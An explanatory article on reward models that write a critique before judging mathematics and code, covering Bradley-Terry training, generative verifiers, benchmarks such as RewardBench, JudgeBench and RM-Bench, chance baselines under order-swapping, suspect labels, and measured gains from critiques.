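# Reward models that reason before judging mathematics and code

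## What does a reward model do when it reasons before judging?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that rates the answers of another model, usually a large language model of the kind behind chatbots. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of the field, describes three main stages at which developers use these ratings. During training, the model under development (the policy) writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm changes the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. After training, the policy can write N answers to a question and the system returns the one with the highest score, a procedure called Best-of-N. Developers can also use the ratings to guide the revision of a finished answer.

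During training, a policy learns whatever earns a high score, including habits unrelated to correctness. When the scores are used to select among a policy's attempts, they determine how often the user gets a correct attempt if the policy has produced one. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) reports that on Terminal-Bench V2, a set of command-line tasks for AI agents, a perfect selector choosing among the attempts of every system on the leaderboard would complete 98.9% of the tasks.

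Older, simpler reward models return only a number. A reasoning reward model first writes an analysis of the answer, then gives its score or verdict. For example, either kind might judge two solutions to the problem "How many integers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 3 or 5?" There are 33 multiples of 3 and 20 multiples of 5, but the six multiples of 15 are in both groups, so the right answer is 33 + 20 − 6 = 47. If one solution reaches 47 and the other leaves out the subtraction and gets 33 + 20 = 53, a good reward model should prefer the first.

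### One number from one pass

To build a scalar reward model, developers take a pretrained language model, remove the part that predicts the next word, and replace it with a layer that turns the network's final internal state into one number. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes this as the standard design. The result is a function r(x, y), the score of answer y to question x. Nobody knows the "true" score of an answer, so training works from comparisons: pairs in which a person, a stronger model or an answer key prefers y⁺ to y⁻. A statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 connects scores to preferences:

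P(y⁺ beats y⁻) = exp r(x, y⁺) / [exp r(x, y⁺) + exp r(x, y⁻)] = σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training minimises the Bradley-Terry loss, which is the negative logarithm of this probability, averaged over all pairs:

L = −E[log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))]

Suppose the model gives the solution ending in 47 a score of 2 and the solution ending in 53 a score of 1. The gap of 1 corresponds to a 73% probability that the first is better, and the loss for the pair is 0.31. If the scores are swapped, the probability falls to 27% and the loss rises to 1.31. Each pair changes the scores in proportion to one minus the probability, so pairs in the wrong order have the most effect on training, and pairs with a wide gap in the right direction have almost none. The formula uses only the gap between the scores, so adding 10 to both changes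 nothing, and a score of 2 on its own does not indicate whether an answer is right.

When every answer is either right or wrong, developers can train the reward model on single solutions instead. *Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual loss as −log r(x, y) for a right solution and −log(1 − r(x, y)) for a wrong one. The score r(x, y) then lies between 0 and 1 and estimates the probability that the solution is correct.

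Neither loss contains anything about arithmetic. Using any feature that separates better answers from worse ones in the training data will lower it. If correct solutions tend to be longer, the model can use length. It can also use a partly true rule, such as "in problems with the word *or*, solutions that subtract something are usually right". That rule picks 47 over 53, but it fails for counting the integers from 1 to 10 divisible by 4 or 7, where no integer is divisible by both, so there is nothing to subtract and the answer is 2 + 1 = 3.

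*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) argues that Bradley-Terry models are prone to this, because a feature like politeness or detail can gain weight in all cases, including those where it is irrelevant. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reports consistent results on RM-Bench, a benchmark that varies the style of right and wrong answers. Its baseline reward model preferred the better answer in 87.6% of the easy cases but only 42.0% of the hard ones, where the worse answer has the more elaborate style. Retraining with weights that depended on answer length alone reversed the pattern, to 46.3% on easy cases and 72.0% on hard ones, so the baseline had evidently relied heavily on length.

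Reward models for mathematics have this problem too. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tested scoring models built for mathematical reasoning by deleting the question and leaving only the solution. The scores changed little. When one of these models chose among 16 solutions, average accuracy over four benchmarks was 66.5% with the question and 66.1% without it, compared with 64.4% with no selection. The paper concludes that such models mostly assess coherence. That may go somewhat too far, since a solution usually repeats the numbers in its problem and lets a reader guess the question, and changing the numbers in the question did change the scores considerably. But the counting problem shows why the concern is real. Without the question, a model can check that 33 + 20 = 53 is correct arithmetic, but not that it is the right calculation for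 the problem.

A scalar model also has to fit its calculation into a single pass through the network. A transformer, the type of network behind nearly all language models, has a fixed stack of layers. Each layer can build only on the results of the layers below, so the number of layers limits how many steps can depend on one another. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) shows that transformers with a constant number of layers and constant numerical precision can compute only functions in AC⁰, a class of very shallow logical circuits. If the same kind of network can write T intermediate steps before answering, it can compute anything that a circuit of T gates can. Each written token goes back into the network as input, so later passes can build on the results of earlier ones. On tasks such as repeated squaring, Li and colleagues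 found that shallow networks succeeded with written steps, while networks without them needed many layers or failed.

The theorem concerns what a network of fixed depth can represent as problems grow, so it does not show that a large scalar model fails at 33 + 20 − 6, which may well fit into a few dozen layers. Judging is also a little easier than solving in this respect, because the solution already contains its intermediate results and one pass can compare many lines at once. The difficulty arises when the judge needs a result that the solution lacks, such as the six multiples of 15, and must calculate further with it. A scalar model can hold that result only in its own layers.

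### Text first, then the score

A reasoning reward model removes this restriction by keeping the ability to generate text. Ankner, Paul and colleagues (2024) describe the simplest version in *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models*. The model samples a critique c from its own distribution p(c | x, y), then computes a score r(x, y, c) from the question, the answer and the critique. Zhang and colleagues don't use a separate scoring layer. After the critique, their model is asked whether the answer is correct, and the score is the probability of the word "Yes". In other designs, the model writes its verdict as text.

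Since the model samples its critique, two runs on the same answer can end in different scores. Feng, He and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization for Generative Preference Modeling*, work out what this does to the Bradley-Terry formula. The probability of a preference now involves an average over all the critiques that the model might have written:

P(y⁺ beats y⁻) = E[p(Yes | y⁺, c⁺)] / (E[p(Yes | y⁺, c⁺)] + E[p(Yes | y⁻, c⁻)])

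No one can enumerate every possible critique, so researchers estimate the averages from a handful of samples. Zhang and colleagues also average when judging, by default taking the mean score of 32 critiques. Feng and colleagues warn that writing a critique first does not automatically improve the verdict, and that a poor training method can make such a model perform worse than an ordinary scalar one.

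An example from Zhang and colleagues shows how written reasoning can help a reward model catch an error. Tim cancels a $60 cable package and subscribes to Netflix for $10 a month, plus Hulu and Disney Plus, which cost $10 each with 20% off for the bundle. The solution under review treats $10 as the combined price of Hulu and Disney Plus, so it prices the bundle at $8 instead of $16 and concludes that Tim saves $42 instead of $34. The scalar model rated this solution 0.999, close to certainty that it was correct. The reasoning model checked each step, recalculated the price of the bundle, and gave an average score of 0.0015. In a second case, where the solution contained an algebra error in a problem about a straight line, the scalar model gave 0.827 and the reasoning model gave 0.438, which is correctly below one half, but only slightly. Both cases were chosen as illustrations, so they don't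 show how often the reasoning helps.

### Solving again or checking the lines

A written analysis can expose a wrong answer in two ways. One is to re-solve the problem and compare results. For mathematics and code, *RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) instructs the judge to produce its own solution first and then evaluate both candidate answers against it. On the counting problem, the judge would list 33, 20 and 6, arrive at 47, and reject 53 because it does not match.

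The other route is to check the given solution line by line. *AgentV-RL* (2026) includes among its baselines a prompt of this type, under which the judge must check at each step whether the algebra is valid, whether the conditions of any theorem hold and whether the conclusion follows from the earlier steps. The judge may not write a full solution of its own. The error in the rival answer is hard to find this way because every line is true. There are 33 multiples of 3, there are 20 multiples of 5, and 33 + 20 is 53. The mistake is treating the sum as an answer to the question, and a checker finds it only by working out what the sum counts and noticing that 15 is counted twice.

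The two routes fail in different ways. When re-solving the problem, a judge that misses the overlap will also get 53 and will approve the wrong answer, with a worked calculation to support it. A judge that checks line by line can reject 53 just by finding that 15 appears twice, even if it never works out that the answer is 47. To confirm that 47 is correct, though, it has to check every line without missing an error. In practice judges mix the two routes. In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained judges by reinforcement learning and observed that the judges came to write their own reference answers and recheck the answers they were given. The central question about these models is how far either route depends on being able to solve the problem.

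### Two answers or one, with or without the key

In pairwise judging, the judge sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one. In pointwise judging, it sees one answer and either scores it or calls it right or wrong. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) represents the right-or-wrong version as a function V(x, y), where the judge writes out its reasoning and then returns 0 or 1. A scalar model is pointwise when used, because it scores one answer at a time even though it learns from pairs.

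Comparing two solutions is a different task from scoring one alone. A judge that sees 47 and 53 together can use the hint that the solutions differ by six and that one of them subtracts something, which a pointwise judge lacks. But a pairwise judge has to choose even when both answers are wrong, and its choice may depend on which answer comes first. Whitehouse and colleagues trained both kinds of judge on the same data and tested them on pairs with one correct and one incorrect answer. Their small pairwise judge (8 billion parameters) changed its verdict in 36.8% of cases when the answers swapped places. The pointwise version scores each answer separately, so order cannot affect its verdict, but it gave both answers the same score in 9.4% of cases.

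Pairwise judging also takes more computation, since 16 candidates need 120 pairwise comparisons but only 16 pointwise scores. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) tests a compromise that compares one randomly chosen candidate with each of the others, which takes 15 comparisons.

A judge that is given the correct answer only has to compare 53 with 47, while a reference-free judge has to assess 53 without it. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 grade pairs of answers to ten mathematics questions, in both orders, and counted how often it accepted a wrong answer as correct. It did so in 14 of 20 judgments with a plain prompt, in 6 when it reasoned first, and in 3 when the prompt included a reference solution. Reasoning therefore brought much of the improvement that the reference did, though not all. Twenty judgments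 by a model from 2023 are thin evidence for the exact sizes of these differences, but the order of the three results is plausible.

GPT-4 in that experiment was a prompted judge, a general model given instructions but no special training for the task. Trained judges get extra training on examples of good and bad verdicts. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues found that prompted judges usually did worse than trained ones on reasoning problems, but general models have improved greatly since then. A trained judge can work without the answer key. For their mathematics data, Whitehouse and colleagues used the known answers to find incorrect solutions, paired these with good ones, and rewarded the judge for picking the good one without ever showing it the key.

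### Why mathematics and code

Researchers can check a judge's verdicts on mathematics and code against known answers and program tests, which don't depend on how well a solution is written. They can hide the answers and test results from the judge, collect its verdicts, and count the errors. Errors are harder to identify with essays or advice, where a disagreement between the judge and a human rater may be a matter of taste.

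Because of the same property, developers often need no judge at all in these fields. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025) notes that simple rules can check answers against well-structured references, which is why work on such rewards has concentrated on mathematics, code and logic puzzles. The language model *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) was trained with task-specific checkers where answers are verifiable and a pairwise reasoning reward model for the rest. A reference-free judge is most useful on problems that nobody has answered yet, and problems whose answer key is hidden from the judge serve as substitutes for these.

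Checking against the answer key also has limits, because a solution that reaches 47 through two mistakes that cancel out counts as correct. Tests for code can be too weak. A program that adds the number of multiples of 3 to the number of multiples of 5, without removing the overlap, gives the right count for every limit up to 14, so only a test with a limit of 15 or more can catch the error.

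## How are verdicts on mathematics and code tested, and what score is chance?

On most tests, a judge's score is the share of questions on which it picks the right answer. The meaning of a score depends partly on where the wrong answers came from, since a difference in style can reveal which answers are wrong. It also depends on what a judge would score by guessing, which is 50% on some tests, 25% on others, and can be as low as 0%.

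### RewardBench and its shortcut

The most widely used test of reward models is RewardBench, which Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*. Its reasoning part has 1,431 pairs, each with a correct and a wrong solution. The code pairs come from HumanEvalPack, an existing collection, and cover 164 programming problems in each of six languages (C++, Go, Java, JavaScript, Python and Rust). The wrong program in each pair has a bug. The 447 mathematics pairs, a subset called PRM Math, each contain a reference solution and a language model's wrong solution. Mathematics and code count equally in the score, and guessing earns 50%.

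The two programs in a code pair can be nearly identical. In one Rust pair printed in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026), the task is to return the second-smallest number in a list. The programs differ only in some starting values and in the number they return when no such element exists, so a judge can't tell them apart by style.

In the mathematics pairs, however, a person wrote the right solution and a model wrote the wrong one. *AceMath* (2024), which describes a family of mathematics models, notes that human solutions are typically shorter and less detailed. On the counting problem, a textbook might give just "33 + 20 − 6 = 47", while a model would take several explained steps to reach 53. A judge that always picks the shorter text would get this pair right without doing any arithmetic.

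Scores on the reasoning part were close to the maximum almost from the start. The best model in the table by Lambert and colleagues had 97.3%. In *JudgeBench*, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) also cite a top score of 97% and suspect contamination, since many developers train reward models on PRM800K, the dataset behind PRM Math. *AceMath* suggests that the difference in style may partly explain the high scores. Both explanations could be true, and some pairs are also easy. Land and Bikel collected verdicts from 114 models, the smallest with 0.8 billion parameters, and every generative model gave the same answer on more than 220 of 1,346 reasoning pairs.

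A later test, RewardMATH, removes the difference in authorship. Each problem has one correct solution, rewritten by GPT-4, and nine wrong solutions by various models. According to *AceMath*, most reward models picked the correct one only about 30% of the time or less. Guessing among ten candidates scores 10%, so the fall is less dramatic than it looks. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) pairs the correct solution with one of the nine wrong ones, drawn at random, for each of the 483 problems, which returns chance to 50%.

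### JudgeBench: two answers from the same model

Tan and colleagues avoided the authorship problem by taking both answers in each pair from the same model. They used questions with an answer key: college-level exam questions from MMLU-Pro, logic puzzles and competition mathematics from LiveBench, and programming-contest problems from LiveCodeBench. GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's strongest models, answered each question several times, and an automatic checker marked every attempt. They dropped the questions on which all attempts were right or all were wrong, and built pairs of one right and one wrong attempt from the rest.

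Suppose GPT-4o tries the counting problem five times and gets 47, 47, 53, 47 and 53. The test keeps the problem and pairs a solution ending in 47 with one ending in 53. If all five attempts had reached 47, the test would have excluded the problem. The idea is that a model that can't answer a question consistently will also struggle to tell its good attempts from its bad ones. The two solutions also tend to look alike because they come from the same model.

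The checker can mark a correct answer wrong because its format is unexpected. A judge could then get credit for the pair by noticing the odd format instead of an error. Tan and colleagues therefore had a smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, extract and check each answer again, and removed the attempts on which it disagreed with the checker. Land and Bikel still found three mathematics pairs with no clear winner and set them aside. In the one they print, both answers choose the correct letter but ignore an instruction to write it five times.

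Drawing all the pairs from one model makes them hardest for that model. Tan and colleagues checked this with a second set of 270 pairs from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. As a judge, Claude scored 64.3% on the GPT-4o pairs but only 44.8% on its own. GPT-4o scored 56.6% on its own pairs and 53.9% on Claude's, so Claude's pairs also seem to be harder in general. The difficulty also depends on what 2024 models could solve. A newer judge may be able to solve nearly all the questions that GPT-4o got right only some of the time.

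The main set has 350 pairs: 154 on knowledge, 98 on reasoning, 56 on mathematics and 42 on coding. With so few mathematics and coding pairs, scores in those categories are imprecise. If a judge's true accuracy is p, its score on n pairs has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). For p near 50%, that is 6.7 percentage points for mathematics and 7.7 for coding, so the usual 95% range extends about 13 points either way for mathematics and 15 for coding. A coding score of 60% therefore doesn't establish that a judge's true accuracy is above 50%. At 90% accuracy, the standard errors are 4.0 and 4.6 points. A single pair changes the mathematics score by 1.8 points and the coding score by 2.4.

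### What guessing earns when the order is swapped

Tan and colleagues show a pairwise judge each pair of answers twice, once in each order, to keep it from gaining by favouring one position. The judge gets the point if it picks the right answer both times, or picks it once and declares a tie the other time. It gets no point if the two verdicts contradict each other or are both ties.

Under this rule, a judge that flips a fair coin at each showing scores ½ × ½ = 25%, because it must pick the right answer in both orders. A judge that always picks the first answer scores 0%, because it is right in only one of the two orders. Order doesn't affect a scalar reward model, so one whose scores are random but stay the same between showings prefers the right answer both times on half the pairs and scores 50%.

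| Judge that can't tell right from wrong | Right in both orders (the score) | Verdict changes with the order | Wrong in both orders | Average accuracy per showing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flips a coin at each showing | 25% | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| Always picks the first answer | 0% | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Scalar model with random scores | 50% | 0% | 50% | 50% |

Allowing ties changes the chance score slightly. A judge that guesses "right", "wrong" or "tie" with equal probability earns a point in three of the nine possible combinations, or 33%, and no other mix of independent guesses scores higher.

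All three judges in the table have the same average accuracy per showing. For a judge that never declares a tie, this average equals the order-swapped score s plus half the share of pairs on which the verdict changes when the order is swapped. Knowing s alone therefore only places the average between s and (1 + s)/2.

GPT-4o's score of 50.9% on JudgeBench with a plain prompt shows that it was unreliable, but not that it was guessing. Tan and colleagues call the score no better than random guessing, but it is twice what coin flips would get. If GPT-4o never declared a tie, it picked the right answer in 51% to 75% of showings, and the low end applies only if it hardly ever changed its verdict when the answers were swapped. If it changed its verdict as often as the small pairwise judge by Whitehouse and colleagues (36.8% of pairs), it would have been right in 69% of showings.

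Some judges scored about as well as coin-flipping, or worse. JudgeLM-7B, a small model trained specifically to judge, scored 25.1%. PandaLM scored 13.1%, or 46 of 350 pairs, where coin-flipping would get about 88. Bad luck can't plausibly explain a gap that large, so PandaLM's verdicts must often have followed the order of the answers or ended in ties.

The coding category shows why different types of judge need different baselines. Four of the five scalar reward models that Tan and colleagues tested got exactly 21 of the 42 coding pairs right, or 50%, and the fifth got 23. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a pairwise judge, got 11, or 26%. All of these scores are about what guessing would give that type of judge, so the gap doesn't show that the scalar models are better at judging code. The strict order-swapped scoring is still useful because it counts self-contradiction as a failure, and a developer who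 needs one verdict can't use a judge that contradicts itself. But it measures accuracy and consistency together, and scalar models are automatically consistent.

### Style grids and longer lists of candidates

RM-Bench, by Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), also takes both answers from GPT-4o. It has 529 mathematics items and 228 code items, and uses answer keys and program tests to determine which answer is right. GPT-4o then rewrites every answer so that each has a short version, a detailed plain-text version and a detailed version with formatting such as headings and lists. Pairing each version of the right answer with each version of the wrong one gives nine comparisons per question.

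In three of the nine comparisons, both answers have the same style, and accuracy on these is the "normal" score. Of the other six, three are easy cases, where the right answer has the more elaborate style, and three are hard cases, where the wrong answer does. Length is almost no help in identifying the right answer in the same-style comparisons. For example, the short mathematics answers average 319 tokens when right and 321 when wrong.

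A judge that always chose the more elaborate answer and guessed when the styles matched would score 100% on easy, 50% on normal and 0% on hard. Its average would be 50%, so its reliance on style would show only in the separate scores. Liu and colleagues found that a leading reward model of 2024 scored only 46.6% under interference from style. Chance is 50% for a scalar model here, so a lower score suggests that the model preferred the wrong answer's style, not that the order of the answers affected it.

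Using only part of the grid can bring a shortcut back. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) kept only the pairs with a short right answer and a long, formatted wrong one. The longer answer was right in 3.8% of these pairs, so a judge could score about 96% by always choosing the shorter one. When they adapted 21 judges to the labels by reweighting the judges' assessments of qualities such as detail and formatting, average accuracy on these pairs rose from 65% to 94%.

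PPE Correctness uses many more answers per question, with 32 for each of its 2,555 questions according to *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026). It is part of the Preference Proxy Evaluations, which *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents as a way to predict, with little compute, how good a policy will be after training on a reward model. Two of its five sources concern mathematics and code, namely MATH (competition problems) and MBPP-Plus (short programming tasks). The others cover exam knowledge, graduate-level science and instruction following, so the overall score is only a limited measure of how well a model judges mathematics or code. Chance also depends on how researchers use the answers. It is 50% when a scalar model chooses between a right and a wrong answer. When a model picks one of the 32, chance is the share of those answers that are right,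 so it is 25% for a question with eight right answers.

In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) object that tests like these reuse public questions, which developers may also have used for training or evaluation. Their test draws mostly on unpublished questions from real users. In nearly all categories, the judge must pick the one right answer from four, so chance is 25%. The 183 mathematics questions range from school physics to college calculus, and Malik and colleagues checked each by hand. The test has no code category.

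Models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original, partly because they must rank the right answer above three wrong ones instead of one. Suppose a scalar model ranks the right answer above any given wrong one 90% of the time. If the three comparisons were independent, it would rank the right answer first in 0.9³ = 73% of cases. In practice the figure should be somewhat higher, because an unusually good right answer helps in all three comparisons. The model's score could therefore drop by up to 17 points even if it separated right from wrong equally well. On the mathematics questions, the best result in the paper's table of top models was 89.8%, by Gemini 2.5 Pro as a prompted judge. The highest-scoring scalar model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, scored 77.6%.

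### Wrong labels

Errors in the answer key limit what even a perfect judge can score. To find them, Land and Bikel estimated an ability θ for each of their 114 models and described the probability that a model agrees with an item's label as

P = c + (d − c) · σ(a(θ − b))

where σ is the same squeezing function as in the Bradley-Terry formula. Here b is the item's difficulty, a is how sharply agreement changes with ability, c is the level of agreement among weak models, and d is the level that the strongest models approach. They fitted the curve to each item twice, once with d = 1 and once with d = 0. If d = 0 fits better, stronger models agree with the label less often than weaker ones, which suggests that the label is wrong.

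They flagged fewer than 1% of the items they analysed in RewardBench's reasoning part, 3 of 41 mathematics pairs and 1 of 37 coding pairs in JudgeBench, and 9% of the items in RewardBench 2's mathematics category. In RM-Bench, 1% to 3% of the mathematics labels and 10% to 12% of the code labels are suspect. Some other RM-Bench pairs contain no wrong answer. In one, both solutions show that the same function is even, and in another, both programs filter a list with the same loop.

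A flag does not prove that a label is wrong. Land and Bikel report that 81% of the flagged items across the seven collections they examined were mislabelled or a matter of taste, but they relied on another model, GPT-5.4, for that assessment. A correctly labelled hard question would also produce a falling curve if strong models shared a mistake on it. Even so, if most of the flags are correct, a judge that was always right could not score much above 90% on RM-Bench's code items, and a higher score might mean that the judge had learned the errors. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which leads the RewardBench 2 table overall, agreed with 78% of the suspect labels, compared with 38% for similar models. Land and Bikel consider contamination a possible cause, though they could not inspect the model's training data.

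### JudgeBench in late 2026

By 2026, judges scored far higher on JudgeBench than they had when it looked so hard. The best results in *JudgeProfile*, published in September, are 93.5% for Kimi-K3 and 90.9% for Qwen3.6-27B, both open models. These figures can't be used as scores for mathematics or code. They come from 154 test pairs, a held-out quarter of the 617 pairs in the GPT-4o and Claude sets combined. (The knowledge category also happens to have 154 pairs.) About half of the 617 pairs are knowledge questions, and a random quarter would contain roughly 22 pairs on mathematics and 18 on coding, which *JudgeProfile* doesn't report separately. *JudgeProfile* also showed each pair in only one order, so chance is 50% instead of 25%.

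*Structured Multi-Criteria Evaluation of Large Language Models with Fuzzy Analytic Hierarchy Process* (He, Smirnov and colleagues, 2026) separates the categories. Its simplest method has the judge rate each answer from 1 to 10 and compares the ratings, so chance is 50%, or slightly less if equal ratings count as errors.

| Judge, in the tests by He and colleagues | Pairs from | Mathematics | Coding | All categories |
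|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | GPT-4o | 89.3% | 92.9% | 88.6% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Claude | 91.2% | 77.4% | 85.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-4o | 91.1% | 78.6% | 85.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Claude | 85.3% | 58.1% | 79.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | GPT-4o | 87.5% | 92.9% | 79.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Claude | 76.5% | 67.7% | 71.1% |

On the GPT-4o pairs, good open judges get about 90% in mathematics, and the better ones do so in coding too. Small differences in the coding scores mean little because there are so few pairs. When He et al. changed the rating scale from 1–10 to 1–5, the coding score of Qwen3.5-35B fell from 92.9% to 85.7%, a difference of three pairs. The coding pairs from Claude look harder for all three judges, but there are only 31 of them, and Qwen3.5-9B's score of 58.1% could be the result of guessing.

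Comparing scores between papers is risky because many papers change the test. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) merges the GPT-4o and Claude pairs, uses 100 of them to develop its method and averages three runs on the rest. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) shows its additional judges each pair once, in a random order. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) lists GPT-4o at both 56.6% and 59.8% overall, from the same category scores. The lower figure weights every pair equally, while the higher one gives the 42 coding pairs as much weight as the 154 knowledge pairs. Limiting a judge in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) to 4,096 tokens lowered its score from 88.3% to 83.7%, because some of its analyses reached the limit before the verdict.

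JudgeBench can no longer distinguish well between the best judges of mathematics and code. On its pairs of GPT-4o responses, Qwen3.5-35B missed only six of 56 in mathematics and three of 42 in coding. If Land and Bikel are right, some of the labels are also wrong. Larger tests, such as CodeJudgeBench, are available for code.

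## Does a written critique make a reward model more accurate?

In 2024, several research groups tested this by training pairs of reward models. Both models in a pair started from the same language model and learned from the same comparisons, but only one used a written critique when scoring. The models with critiques were usually more accurate. On mathematics and code, though, the effect ranged from a gain of 20 points to a loss of 18, depending mainly on which model wrote the critiques and how good the reward model already was.

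### Critique-out-Loud

Ankner and colleagues train their model in three steps. First, Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, a large model from Meta, writes a critique of every answer in the training data, and a smaller model learns to imitate these critiques. The smaller model then writes its own critiques of the same answers, which replace the large model's. Finally, the smaller model gets a scoring layer and learns to score each answer together with its own critique of it. The loss in this last step is

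L = −E[log σ(r(x, y⁺, c⁺) − r(x, y⁻, c⁻))] − λ E[log p(c⁺ | x, y⁺) + log p(c⁻ | x, y⁻)]

The first term is the Bradley-Terry loss, except that the score also depends on the critique c. The second is the ordinary loss for generating text, which keeps the model able to write critiques while it learns to score. The weight λ sets the balance between them. The best values of λ were 1.25 for the 8-billion-parameter model and 0.75 for the 70-billion-parameter model.

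Ankner and colleagues trained the scalar models on the same pairs of answers and tuned those models' training settings separately. On RewardBench, the critique models scored 4.65 points higher at 8B and 5.84 points higher at 70B, averaged over all four categories (chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning). They scored higher in every category, but the exact gain on mathematics and code is uncertain because the reasoning results appear only in charts. Those charts show about 87% for the 8B critique model and 92% to 94% for the 70B one.

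When Ankner and colleagues trained the score on the large model's original critiques instead of the reward model's own, average accuracy fell by 5.60 points at 8B and 3.03 points at 70B, enough to put the 8B model about one point below the scalar model. The counting problem from earlier shows how this can happen. The large model's critique of the answer 53 would probably point out that the multiples of 15 are counted twice, so the scoring layer learns to rely on critiques. In use, it gets critiques from the smaller reward model, which may miss the overlap and praise the solution. A scoring layer trained on the reward model's own critiques can learn how much weight to give such praise.

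Averaging the scores from up to 16 critiques raised accuracy on reasoning by at most 0.70 percentage points for the 8B model and 0.49 for the 70B model, and did not help in the other categories. The 0.70-point gain amounts to only about ten of the 1,431 reasoning pairs, and it came from the shortest solutions, those of one or two sentences. On longer solutions, accuracy declined once the average included more than eight critiques. Averaging can cancel out occasional mistakes, but not one that the model makes nearly every time.

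A correct verdict does not always come from the critique. In one example from Ankner and colleagues, the 8B model scores the right solution to an algebra problem higher even though its critique marks the wrong solution's answer as correct.

### Critiques as a substitute for data

A few months earlier, Ye, Greenlee-Scott and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques*, had tested a design in which a separate model writes the critiques. That model writes a one-paragraph critique of each answer, in both training and testing, and a scalar reward model scores the answer and critique together. The training data were 5,000 conversations in which people had marked the better answer. For a reward model built on a 35-billion-parameter base model from the company Cohere, accuracy on RewardBench's reasoning category was 71.8% without critiques, 81.4% with critiques by Command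 R+ (a larger Cohere model), and 85.3% with critiques by GPT-4 Turbo.

The advantage shrank with more training data. Ye and colleagues repeated the comparison with up to 200,000 pairs, using critiques by Command R+. They report that the critique models led by more than 10 points on reasoning and that this gap had closed by 20,000 examples. But they also write that the critique models stayed ahead on reasoning throughout, so a small lead may have remained.

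They also estimate that one pair with high-quality critiques is as useful as 40 ordinary pairs, because 5,000 pairs with GPT-4 Turbo's critiques gave a better RewardBench average than 200,000 pairs without critiques. With Command R+'s critiques, 5,000 pairs were as useful as about 90,000 ordinary pairs, a ratio of 18. Neither ratio applies to reasoning in particular, because the average includes the chat category. There, the model without critiques scored only 25% after 5,000 examples but 91% after 10,000, so much of the benefit of extra data was basic competence at judging chat.

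It makes sense that reward models need less training data when they learn from critiques. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* points out that a preference label doesn't show which property of the answers decided it, so a scalar model has to infer this from many similar pairs. If the label only marks 47 as better than 53, the reason could be the subtraction, the length or the layout. If a critique mentions the double-counted multiples of 15, the reason is clear from a single pair.

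If critiques only reduced the amount of training data needed, a scalar model with enough good data would do just as well. NVIDIA reports that Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward, a scalar model trained only on the public HelpSteer2 dataset, scores 98.1% on RewardBench's reasoning category, higher than any critique model discussed here. This is some support for the idea, but RewardBench is a poor test of it, because a scalar model could match critique models on the mathematics pairs by learning to recognise human writing. Scores this close to 100% also leave little room to measure any advantage from critiques. A better test would use problems harder than those in the training data.

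### The verdict as the next word

Zhang and colleagues ran tests of this kind with their generative verifiers, which use the probability of "Yes" as the score. Training is ordinary next-word prediction, with "Yes" as the target after a right solution and "No" after a wrong one. They compared a scalar verifier with two generative ones, of which one gave its verdict immediately and the other wrote a critique first. Both generative verifiers also practised writing correct solutions, so the full loss is

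L = L_verify + λ L_solve

where each term is a next-word loss and λ was 1/4 for mathematics. This practice made the verdicts more accurate, although too much of it made them worse.

The verifier that answered immediately did about as well as the scalar verifier, or slightly better. It was also trained on correct solutions, so neither that training nor the new output format can explain the larger gain with critiques.

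For mathematics, Zhang and colleagues trained verifiers of up to 9 billion parameters on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, and used them to choose among solutions by Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro. The best verifier raised the share of GSM8K problems solved from 73% to 93.4% with 16 solutions per problem. On MATH, which has much harder competition problems and wasn't part of the training, the share rose from 28% to 44.6% with 32 solutions. Both gains are relative to taking a single solution from Gemini, so they don't show how much the critiques added over a scalar verifier. In a direct comparison on MATH, the critique-writing verifier needed only about five solutions to match the scalar verifier's result with 32, but by default it wrote 32 critiques of each solution.

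Results on the mathematics questions in MMLU, a collection of exam questions, show the two gains separately. Here too, the verifiers had trained only on grade-school problems.

| MMLU subject | One solution, no verifier | Scalar verifier | Verifier that writes critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary mathematics | 80.1% | 90.6% | 91.1% |
| High-school mathematics | 52.2% | 74.8% | 76.1% |
| College mathematics | 47.6% | 53.0% | 56.1% |
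| Abstract algebra | 37.9% | 50.0% | 53.5% |

Most of the improvement comes from having any verifier at all. Critiques add 0.5 to 3.5 points, with larger gains in the harder subjects. This could be because writing helps with the calculation itself, but the elementary questions also leave less room for improvement.

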